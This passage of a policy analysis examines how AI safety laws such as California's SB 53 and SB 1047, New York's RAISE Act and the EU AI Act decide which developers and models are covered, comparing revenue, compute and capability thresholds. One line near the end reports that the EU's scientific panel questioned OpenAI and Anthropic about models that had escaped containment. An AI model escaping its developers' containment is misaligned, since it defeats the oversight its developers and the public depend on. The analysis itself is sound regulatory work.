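On these assumptions, a company with $5 million in revenue could not meet the full duties and stay in business for long, while one with $5 billion could easily afford them. Costs would rise somewhat with size, since a bigger developer has more models to test. But even if the biggest company spent ten times as much, $20 million, that would be 0.4% of its revenue, a hundredth of the smallest company's share. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would also fall more heavily on small companies if legislators extended it unchanged, since it equals a fifth of the smallest company's revenue and 0.02% of the largest's.

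Cost is a good reason not to give a $5 million company the same duties as a $5 billion one, but a much weaker reason to give it no duties, because the lighter set would cost it 0.4% of revenue. Legislators accepted that reasoning when they created a lower tier for frontier developers with less revenue. Cost alone cannot explain why that tier should not extend below 10^26 operations.

Compliance also costs little compared with training. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and full compliance would add about 1.4%. The July 8 bill included a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers", but the committee apparently struck it out when it added the revenue test. So today the revenue test mostly relieves companies that have already been able to pay more than $100 million for computing.

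A better argument for the revenue test is that computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by 90%, the same run would cost $14 million, compliance would add a seventh to that cost, and the compute threshold would start to cover companies with little money. The full duties would already be a heavy burden for a developer far below the threshold. They would add nearly half to the cost of a run of 3 × 10^24 operations, which is about $4 million at today's illustrative prices.

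Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. That may be true of a company that already has a safety framework, but a start-up would have to build one. One of Anthropic's arguments for the law was that, without it, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs. An exempt rival can create the same temptation, so the "level playing field" in Anthropic's letter includes only the companies the law covers.

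### Revenue and the ability to pay

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. It understates the resources of a laboratory funded by investors and overstates those of a distributor that keeps 1% of its $600 million in revenue as profit.

Spending is often a better guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Including planned spending brings in a well-funded newcomer before its first sale. But the threshold is high. The hypothetical laboratory with $3 billion from investors and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have spent about $280 million on the run, so it would need another $720 million of research spending in the same year to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the number only as an illustration,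 and legislators could choose a lower one.

Anthropic has since combined the two measures. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it could cover a rich company whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 does not. It would still leave out a small company with a strong open-weight model. In separate recommendations for a federal law, Anthropic would limit the requirements to "established frontier developers", which could exclude a newcomer even if it had the best model.

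Research spending is harder to define than revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts work on models meant to match or surpass "typical human cognition" in reasoning or adaptability, and a company could dispute for years which of its engineers do that work.

### The criteria for a workable definition

Legislators wrote a preference for simple tests into SB 53. Before the Department of Technology recommends a new definition, section 22757.14(b) requires it to consider whether the definition can be applied before training or deployment, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

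The July bill gave the Attorney General the same list, and the sponsors traced it to the California working group's report. The items are aims, not strict conditions, so the department could recommend a test that did badly on one if it had good reason.

Revenue does well on all three. The law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company knows by early January whether it exceeded the threshold. Accountants already measure revenue, and investors can read a listed company's accounts. A private company's revenue is harder for the public to check, but its audits and tax returns record it.

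Compute also lets regulators determine early who is covered. According to Caputo (2025), it appeals to regulators because they can track which companies are buying the resources for large training runs, predict roughly how capable the models will be, and keep the burdens on big companies "that can best bear them". He also warns that this reasoning weakens as progress depends less on pretraining, the long initial run on a mass of text. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by also counting the compute used for later reinforcement learning.

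A compute threshold is hard to keep simple. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, someone has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. A model that keeps learning after release may have no clear end to its training. A developer might also use a more efficient design discovered by a frontier model to build a powerful model with little compute, and a legislator could reasonably want to count that model too. States could answer these questions differently, so the same threshold of 10^26 could cover different companies in different states.

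A test for coverage based on risk does worst. It can't show early on whether a developer is covered, and a model's dangers may be hardest to judge during training, when some of them could first arise. An outside tester would need access to the model and some agreement about which results are alarming. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous property brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to look. This is a serious problem because SB 53 relies heavily on developers' own tests.

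But the three criteria only measure how easy a definition is to apply. A law covering every company founded in an even-numbered year would satisfy all of them. The department can use them to choose between tests that cover roughly the right developers, but not to show that a revenue or compute test covers those developers.

### Few regulators and many developers

Supporters also worry about overloading the state. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, and they expect a shortage of officials with the time and technical skill to understand those companies, even if there is enough money. Suppose a state office has ten technical analysts. Each could get to know one company well if the office had ten to follow, but would be responsible for fifty if it had 500.

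The shortage of staff is a strong objection to licensing or inspecting hundreds of small developers, but a weak one to requiring them to report serious incidents, because that duty creates almost no work for the office until an incident happens. Requiring more developers to publish safety frameworks would also add little work, since California does not approve frameworks or set standards for them, unless an official decides to study one.

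Exempting developers and then reporting on them also takes work, because someone has to find out which exempt developers have capable models and must do so without the documents that the law requires large companies to provide.

### Staying below the line

Any threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay under it. The obvious way to stay under a revenue threshold is to put the AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells almost nothing, but the affiliate rule in SB 53 blocks this.

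Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a similar trick, in which a company splits its research budget among several entities, and found plenty of legal tools against it. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a shell company and its owners, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law can treat nominally separate employers as one if they run as a single enterprise, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. Their argument is convincing for a famous company with an odd new subsidiary, but less so for a group of investors and suppliers who support a laboratory without any of them controlling it.

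Developers have more room to understate compute by choosing what to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate artificial text for the training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the text counts and 7 × 10^25 if it doesn't. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications but does not specify whether to include the compute used to generate training data.

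*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data preparation and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. It warns that developers could "game the system" if regulators ignored repeated computation and abandoned branches of development. But it would exclude freely available resources. That is fair to small developers, who should not have to account for work that others gave away, though it means a developer could build a capable model on open resources and truthfully report a small total.

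Whether companies would try to avoid the law depends on the duties they would escape. A company with $5 billion in revenue has little reason to weaken its best model to save an assumed $2 million a year. It might do so if the law exposed it to large lawsuits or let the state block a release, as Anthropic's 2026 proposal would. California's light duties therefore make avoidance less of a problem than it would be under a stricter law with the same thresholds.

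### Who should decide to widen the law

There is a reasonable argument for leaving this decision to the Legislature, as the July clause did for smaller and lagging developers. Binding hundreds of small companies means choosing between safety and expense for the whole state, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. An Attorney General who both enforced the law and decided whom it covered could keep expanding the office's reach. Start-ups could also plan their spending more confidently if their duties could change only through a new statute.

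The argument is weaker against the Attorney General, whom Californians elect, than against the appointed head of a department or board. The July bill also applied the principle inconsistently, since it let the Attorney General rewrite the definition for rich developers at the frontier. That difference might be justified because large companies can afford to challenge an unfair regulation in court and small ones can't. But this supports giving small companies procedural protection, such as a hearing or a right of appeal, at least as much as it supports requiring a new statute every time.

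Supporters can also argue that a narrower law is easier to pass. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that industry and government mostly agree on treating the most advanced systems as a distinct category, so a law limited to them has a political advantage. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the narrower SB 53, which seems to confirm this.

However, the two bills differed much more in what they required than in whom they covered. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so it also exempted small developers, which Newsom criticized. It would have required covered developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down, and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The fine for a first offense could have been up to 10% of what the developer spent on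 compute for the model. The veto is therefore poor evidence that covering more developers would cause a bill with light requirements to fail.

The higher revenue threshold is somewhat better evidence, since legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted their complaint about small developers.

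### An exemption that outlives its reasons

An exemption meant for the early years of a technology can easily last much longer. The companies it exempts have a reason to defend it, and those just above the threshold have a reason to ask for a higher one. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in about seven weeks, before the law applied to anyone.

Fixed thresholds cover slightly more developers over time, even without new legislation. Inflation and growth push more companies past $500 million, and cheaper computing pushes more models past the compute threshold. But the exemption does not adjust for better training methods.

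Anthropic called for periodic review of the thresholds, and California requires a yearly report on them. Either way, the exemption continues if legislators do nothing. Legislators could have made the exemption expire on a set date unless they voted to renew it, so that its defenders would have to show periodically that smaller developers still posed little danger. Neither the July bill nor the enacted law includes an expiration date.

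## The case for covering models by their risk, whatever the developer's size

A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous whether or not its developer is rich. Critics of size-based exemptions therefore argue that a law against catastrophic risk should cover models based on what they can do. They disagree about whether the problem is exempting developers with low revenue or exempting models trained with little compute, and legislators could address either exemption separately.

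### Who makes the argument

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected to regulating AI models based on their size. He wrote that the debate was over whether to set a threshold by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." He worried that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security.

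He also thought SB 1047 was too broad, because it would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted legislators to consider whether a system is used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Those criteria suit a model that screens loan applicants better than one that helps a terrorist, who could use it on a laptop at home. His warning about small but dangerous models is more useful for addressing catastrophic misuse.

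Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It doesn't resolve either complaint, but it collects some of the evidence he wanted future rules to be based on.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that SB 53 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September 2025, they urged legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that they described as a small entity with models similar in capability to those of large developers.

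The trade groups overlook the bill's lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue. They would have been right to say that the bill doesn't require these developers to have a safety framework or conduct risk assessments, which is still a serious gap.

The trade groups' argument that small developers can build dangerous models could support giving those developers the same duties as large ones. It could also support rejecting the bill, since a law that misses dangerous models may not justify the burden it places on everyone else. The rest of their letter fits the case for rejection better. The groups wanted lower penalties, at least 60 days to correct violations and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They did not propose replacing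 the revenue threshold with a test of model risk.

Whatever their motives, the point about small developers could be correct. But they closed by asking for a risk-based framework "for all frontier models", and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Dropping the revenue test would extend the full duties to a laboratory that has $3 billion from investors and a model above that threshold. It would not cover a small developer whose models are below the threshold, and it would cover DeepSeek only if DeepSeek had trained a model with that much compute.

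The critics' best support comes from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It also cited DeepSeek, and added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as small by a conventional measure such as head count. A revenue test could cover a large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, because revenue matters only after a company has trained a frontier model.

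The trade groups quoted only part of the working group's advice. Its default rule is that a threshold should match the law's purpose. If legislators want to encourage start-ups, exempting small businesses may be appropriate. If they want to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, they should sort developers by how their models perform on tests of those capabilities. SB 53 has both purposes, so the advice supports different thresholds for different duties more than it supports removing the revenue test altogether.

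Some safety advocates also consider SB 53 too narrow, though mostly in other respects. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law lacks independent verification, minimum standards and a way to respond to emergencies. The group doesn't object to the exemption for smaller developers, but it wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers are covered, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. It concedes that California's legislators can update theirs more easily.

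### How capable models stay below a compute threshold

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities without crossing a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, or expand an existing model into a larger one. It can also let the finished model use more computing power on each question, which adds nothing to training compute.

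Regulators would struggle to catch some of this even if the law prohibited it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and a third jurisdiction it examined all relied on developers to report their own compute. None had an independent technical way to verify those reports, or to check whether a developer had avoided the threshold by copying a larger model's abilities or splitting its training between organizations.

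A compute threshold may also distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones less well each year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each extra unit of compute improves performance by less than the one before, so the advantage of very large models over cheap ones shrinks. This is a forecast, and it could prove wrong if a new training method increases the benefit of scale.

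The working group concluded that compute may still work well as a first filter for finding, with little effort, developers who deserve closer scrutiny, but that legislators should not rely on it alone. *Beyond Training* similarly supports using it as a "pre-screen". The remaining problems are how low to set the compute threshold and how to examine the models that exceed it.

### One open-weight model under five designs

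The hypothetical small developer described above has a few million dollars in revenue and an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. Training it cost about $4 million at the illustrative prices used earlier. In this example, much of the training text also came from a leading company's chatbot. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, the model scores 50 out of 100 as released, and 62 after someone spends a few thousand dollars on extra biology training. These scores, and the other scores and testing costs below, are invented.

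A law with a capability trigger would name a test and a threshold score, say 60, and impose duties on any developer whose model reached it. Those duties might include publishing a safety framework, assessing the model's risks and taking precautions before release. The example model scores 50 as released, so the law would not cover it. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning. On that basis, the example model scores 62 and would be covered.

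The same framework recommends setting a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, based on their capability as released. A regulator should make this adjustment only once. If fine-tuning adds 12 points to a model's capability score, a threshold of 48 for the model as released is equivalent to a threshold of 60 for the fine-tuned model. Applying the threshold of 48 to the fine-tuned model would count those 12 points twice, although a regulator might have other reasons to be stricter with a model that nobody can recall.

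Even an accurate score isn't enough to decide what the developer should do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can warrant different treatment if, for example, attackers already have a substitute for one of them, or defenders can put one to use faster. This is a good reason for a high score to lead to a review of the release rather than an automatic ban.

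A second design would rely on a leading company's judgment about when a model needs stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, calls for stronger evaluations, security and safeguards when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. Legislators could record the scores of the first model for which a leading company applied such safeguards, then require precautions from anyone whose model later matched those scores. No published bill appears to take this approach.

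Suppose the leading company's model scored 60 on the virus test in 2025, and the example model reaches 62 in 2027 after fine-tuning. The example model's developer would have duties even if the best models by then score 95. A definition of "frontier" that moves with the leaders would exempt that developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The example model would fall outside that definition, even though it could do everything that alarmed the leading company two years earlier. The paper also suggests that separate thresholds for particular areas of risk could cover some systems outside its main definition.

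The weakness of matching is that the leading company may have acted because it could not rule out a danger, and the law would then turn its caution into a duty for all its followers. A company that knew this might switch on safeguards early to burden its competitors, or delay them to avoid a public dispute. The safeguards also might not transfer. A company that hosts its model can block dangerous requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users can more easily remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. For the example developer, an effective precaution might be to remove dangerous material from the training data or not release the parameters at all.

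Legislators could instead set a lower compute threshold for one dangerous field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data. A training run at the lower threshold would cost about $140,000 at the illustrative prices. The working group observed that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, which is a technical reason for setting different thresholds.

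A biological threshold would cover the hypothetical company that builds only protein or DNA models, which SB 53 misses because those models are not foundation models. But it would miss the example model, which used thirty times the lower compute threshold but learned mostly from ordinary text. It would also miss the drug-design system that researchers turned towards chemical weapons in 2022, because that system designed small molecules, not biological sequences. Such a threshold works only for dangers that someone has already linked to a particular kind of data.

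The first version of New York's RAISE Act, *A. 6453*, also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model.

This clause would not have covered the example developer, because the bill's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, including over $5 million on at least one of them. New York's leaders agreed to replace the spending test with a revenue test, but National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) pointed out that distillation alone would still not bring a developer under the law. The clause mattered mainly for rich companies. Under the spending test, a company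 that spent $25 million on each of five distilled models would have become a large developer without training any model above 10^26 operations.

Removing the spending condition would still leave some distilled models exempt. The larger model had to exceed the compute threshold itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model was exempt. The smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which might exclude one that had learned biology from the larger model but was much worse at everything else. Outsiders would also have trouble proving where the training text came from, unless the larger model's developer had kept records of a customer buying enormous amounts of output. The 2026 amendments brought New York's definitions close to California's, which have no distillation clause.

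The last design is a tier of light obligations for every developer above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations. These developers would register their models, name a contact and report serious incidents. The European Union already places some obligations on all general-purpose models and adds heavier ones above 10^25 operations, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. California has a partial version of this tier, in which developers below its threshold can report serious incidents voluntarily.

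Incident reporting imposes little burden, but the working group cited evidence that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. It also said that developers must be equipped to notice incidents. The example developer is mostly unequipped to do this, because strangers run its model on their own machines. Registration would be more useful for this developer, because the state would learn that the model exists before anyone can download it.

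This table shows who would test the example model under each design.

| Design | Covers the example model? | Who would test it, and when | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Yes, if testers fine-tune it first | The developer or an outside evaluator, after training and before release | The developer, unless the state subsidizes small firms |
| Match with a leading company's model | Yes, if testers fine-tune it first | The developer or an outside evaluator, before release, using the leading company's tests | The developer, though the leading company has already paid to design the tests |
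| Lower threshold for biological models | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Distillation clause of the first RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Light tier above 10^24 operations | Yes | Nobody at first, though a regulator could choose it for testing once registered | The developer for registration, the state for any test |

### Objections to testing

Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so a capability trigger takes effect late. The working group noted that it is hard to make developers perform duties before they can know whether those duties apply to them.

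This objection is weaker for open-weight models. The irreversible step is the upload, and the developer has time to test the model after training and before uploading it. A law could require test results and 30 days' notice before an open release. The objection is stronger for duties during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft or limiting how employees use an unfinished model. Legislators could keep a compute threshold for those duties and use a capability trigger for duties at release.

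Cost is a harder problem for small developers. If specialists charged $500,000 to examine a model thoroughly, the example developer would pay an eighth of its training budget. A cheap automated test could first identify which models need a full examination. If 40 developers each registered a model in a year, testing them all at, say, $10,000 each and fully examining five high scorers would cost $2.9 million, compared with $20 million for fully examining all 40. Large frontier developers will have to pay a share of the New York regulator's costs once the RAISE Act takes effect, and a state could fund these tests the same way.

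Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators may get lenient ones. The draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would partly address this. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, so it might be better for a regulator to assign evaluators.

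People will also dispute the results, sometimes with good reason. On a test of 50 equally hard questions, a model that would answer 60% correctly in the long run could easily score between 46% and 74% by luck. With 1,000 questions, that range narrows to about 57% to 63%. More questions would not show whether a high-scoring model would help a novice in a real laboratory, which is what matters under the law.

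In June 2025, the working group called thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but doubted that anyone yet knew which evaluations to trust. It looked for guidance to the American and British government institutes that test models, and to companies' own safety frameworks. Early the next year, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reported that there was still no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model with open weights. An evaluation score is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring a closer look at a model, but a weak one for heavy penalties.

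Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, that developers would avoid testing if a bad result brought them under the law, applies mainly to a badly designed trigger. Legislators can require testing based on something the developer cannot avoid knowing, such as having used more than 10^24 operations. They can then treat any untested model above that amount as if it had failed, so that developers gain nothing by avoiding the tests.

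A developer could still test carelessly, for example by making little effort to fine-tune the model first. If the weights are open, outsiders can download the model and repeat the test, but they would find any mistake only after the release. The working group counted the ability to repeat tests as an advantage of risk evaluations over training compute, which outsiders can verify only if someone monitors the computers. A fine might deter a Californian company from cheating, but a foreign company with no assets in the state could ignore it. DeepSeek, the trade groups' example, might be among the hardest developers for California to compel to test.

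Letting developers decide whether they are covered would be worse. The working group cited research on an earlier New York AI law, where this arrangement had led to "widespread null compliance". Combining a low compute threshold with registration would leave developers less room to decide this for themselves.

### Risk tests in the proposals of 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would test models for danger, but they mostly still use size to decide whose models to examine. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill applies only to developers that build very large models and exceed its threshold for AI revenue or AI research spending. The example model's developer could fall outside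 those rules even if the model scored 100 on the virus test.

The size test in Anthropic's framework counts a company's revenue from AI rather than its total sales, so it partly addresses the working group's complaint about generic measures.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes protecting leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. The tests would be required only of companies that accepted this exchange, so a small developer that didn't want the protection could go on releasing models without any test.

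Senators have also been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care could suit the view that risk should matter more than size, because reasonable care usually depends on how much harm someone can foresee. But the draft would also override state AI laws, so if its definitions left out small developers, California might be unable to cover them itself.

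The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, also sets stricter requirements for larger developers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes requirements for large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and for the very largest to have licensed outside verifiers. The bill would also leave out the example developer, at least at first. But a federal official could adjust its thresholds by rule as the technology changed, without a new law from Congress.

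## The case for letting a regulator extend the law

If only a legislature can bring a dangerous model's developer under the law, the developer may release the model long before any statute takes effect. Some advocates, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, would therefore let a regulator extend the law based on its own findings. The European Union has already given this power to the European Commission, its executive body. The Commission can change the compute threshold or designate a single model that falls below it.

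### How European designation works

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model some basic duties, mainly to document the model, summarize its training data and respect copyright. A provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, according to Commission guidance reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The Act has no revenue test, so the hypothetical laboratory with $3 billion from investors would automatically have the heavier duties. The company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would also have them, but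 the small developer with an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would not.

*Article 52*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue with the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the heavier duties apply.

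The Commission must justify designating a model below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria it must apply, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, performance on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and its reach in the European market. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

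The Commission uses these criteria to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. If the small developer's model scored 62 on the virus test described earlier, just above the danger threshold, and the best models scored 95, the Commission would struggle to call their capabilities equivalent. It could rely on the model's impact instead, but people can run an open-weight model on their own machines without registering, so its users may be hard to count. The European power is therefore better suited to covering a developer with little money and a leading model than a developer behind the frontier.

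It may also come too late for an open release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The duty to notify can begin before a model reaches the market, but it doesn't apply to a small developer below the threshold.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, giving detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The provider can also sue in the EU's General Court, normally within two months of the decision. EU law generally gives a company a hearing before an official decides against it, although the express right to be heard in the implementing rules on EUR-Lex concerns fines.

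The Act's recitals call for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but the Act does not exempt them from the systemic-risk duties. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small company could in theory owe more than it earns in a year. Designation would also end the open-weight developer's relief from some documentation duties, because that relief does not extend to models with systemic risk.

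The Commission changes the general threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. They have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding capability benchmarks.

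The regulator could just as easily use this power to shrink the law's coverage. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu reports that the industry code of practice assumes only 5 to 15 companies will have systemic-risk duties, while hundreds of models may pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The easy remedy for this mismatch is to raise the threshold, which would put small developers further outside the law.

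### What the Commission has done so far

As far as public records show, by December 2026 the Commission had not designated any model below the threshold or revised the threshold, and the scientific panel had not issued an alert. Article 52 has applied since August 2, 2025, so the Commission has had this power for about 16 months.

The Commission seems to have had other priorities. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document postponed the rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026. When the panel met on November 23, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026), which covers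 a discussion among national governments five days earlier, mentions incidents and new capabilities but not designation.

The Commission was much faster to use its power to demand information. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first binding requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set covered safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. After a special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

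Sixteen months without a designation weakens the claim that a regulator will act quickly because it has the power to. The power may still be useful. Perhaps no model below 10^25 operations has yet matched the leading models, or the possibility of designation has made some developers more careful.

### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

The closest American equivalent was in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to reset two compute thresholds, one for training a model and one for fine-tuning a model the law already covered, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the new thresholds.

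The board would have had nine members. The governor would have chosen five, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members. None could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which might have made the industry seat hard to fill.

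The thresholds had to cover models that posed a "significant risk" of helping to cause critical harm, whether or not they were at the frontier. Proposed amendments from June 2024 had referred to models with the "greatest risk", which would have kept the agency focused on the leading companies.

However, the agency could not change the bill's cost tests. The compute used to train a covered model had to cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation, and only legislators could alter that figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) stressed this limit to reassure small developers. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, but that would not have brought any model trained with fewer than 7 × 10^25 operations under the law.

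So the agency could have covered the rich company's model of 8 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $112 million, but never the small developer's model, which cost about $4 million. As computing got cheaper, the agency could have covered even fewer models. If prices halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would cost too little to be covered, whatever threshold the agency chose. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a power that had no fixed cost test but could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. Legislators later removed that power.

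Section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives New York's new AI office a narrower power, mainly over what developers disclose. The legislature's examples include information about the aftermath of an incident and the transmission of safety frameworks to the office. The section doesn't mention changing definitions. Elsewhere, the Act lets the office designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of New York's incident-reporting rules, but it gives the office no similar power to designate developers.

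New York's courts would probably stop the office from interpreting section 1429 more broadly. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. In 2014 it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for the same reason. The office would have an even weaker case than the health officials did if it lowered a threshold that legislators had written into the statute.

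### For and against giving a regulator the power

Speed matters most when a developer is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing a model's parameters. A regulator that works all year can respond in weeks, while a legislature may not be in session. For a gradual change, such as falling training costs, amending the law once a year is probably fast enough.

Designation can also target one model without affecting hundreds of others. Suppose 500 developers have each trained a model with more than 10^24 operations, and three of those models are dangerous. Lowering the general threshold to 10^24 would bind all 500 developers to reach three. A regulator could designate only those three, though it would first have to identify the dangerous models.

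A regulator has little advantage over a legislator with a good adviser unless it can recruit specialists who have tested AI models independently. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But national governments insisted on quotas for the EU's scientific panel. Each member state gets at least one expert, and 80% of the seats go to people from the EU and four neighboring countries. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) for choosing specialists with a record of independent model testing, and complained that earlier expert groups had included only generalists.

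Developers can reasonably object that they won't know in advance whether the law will cover them. A start-up that plans a model of 3 × 10^24 operations can check it against a fixed threshold, but can't easily predict how an official will weigh a list of criteria. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by forbidding the regulator to designate any model below a floor, such as 10^24 operations, and by letting developers ask for a ruling before they train a model.

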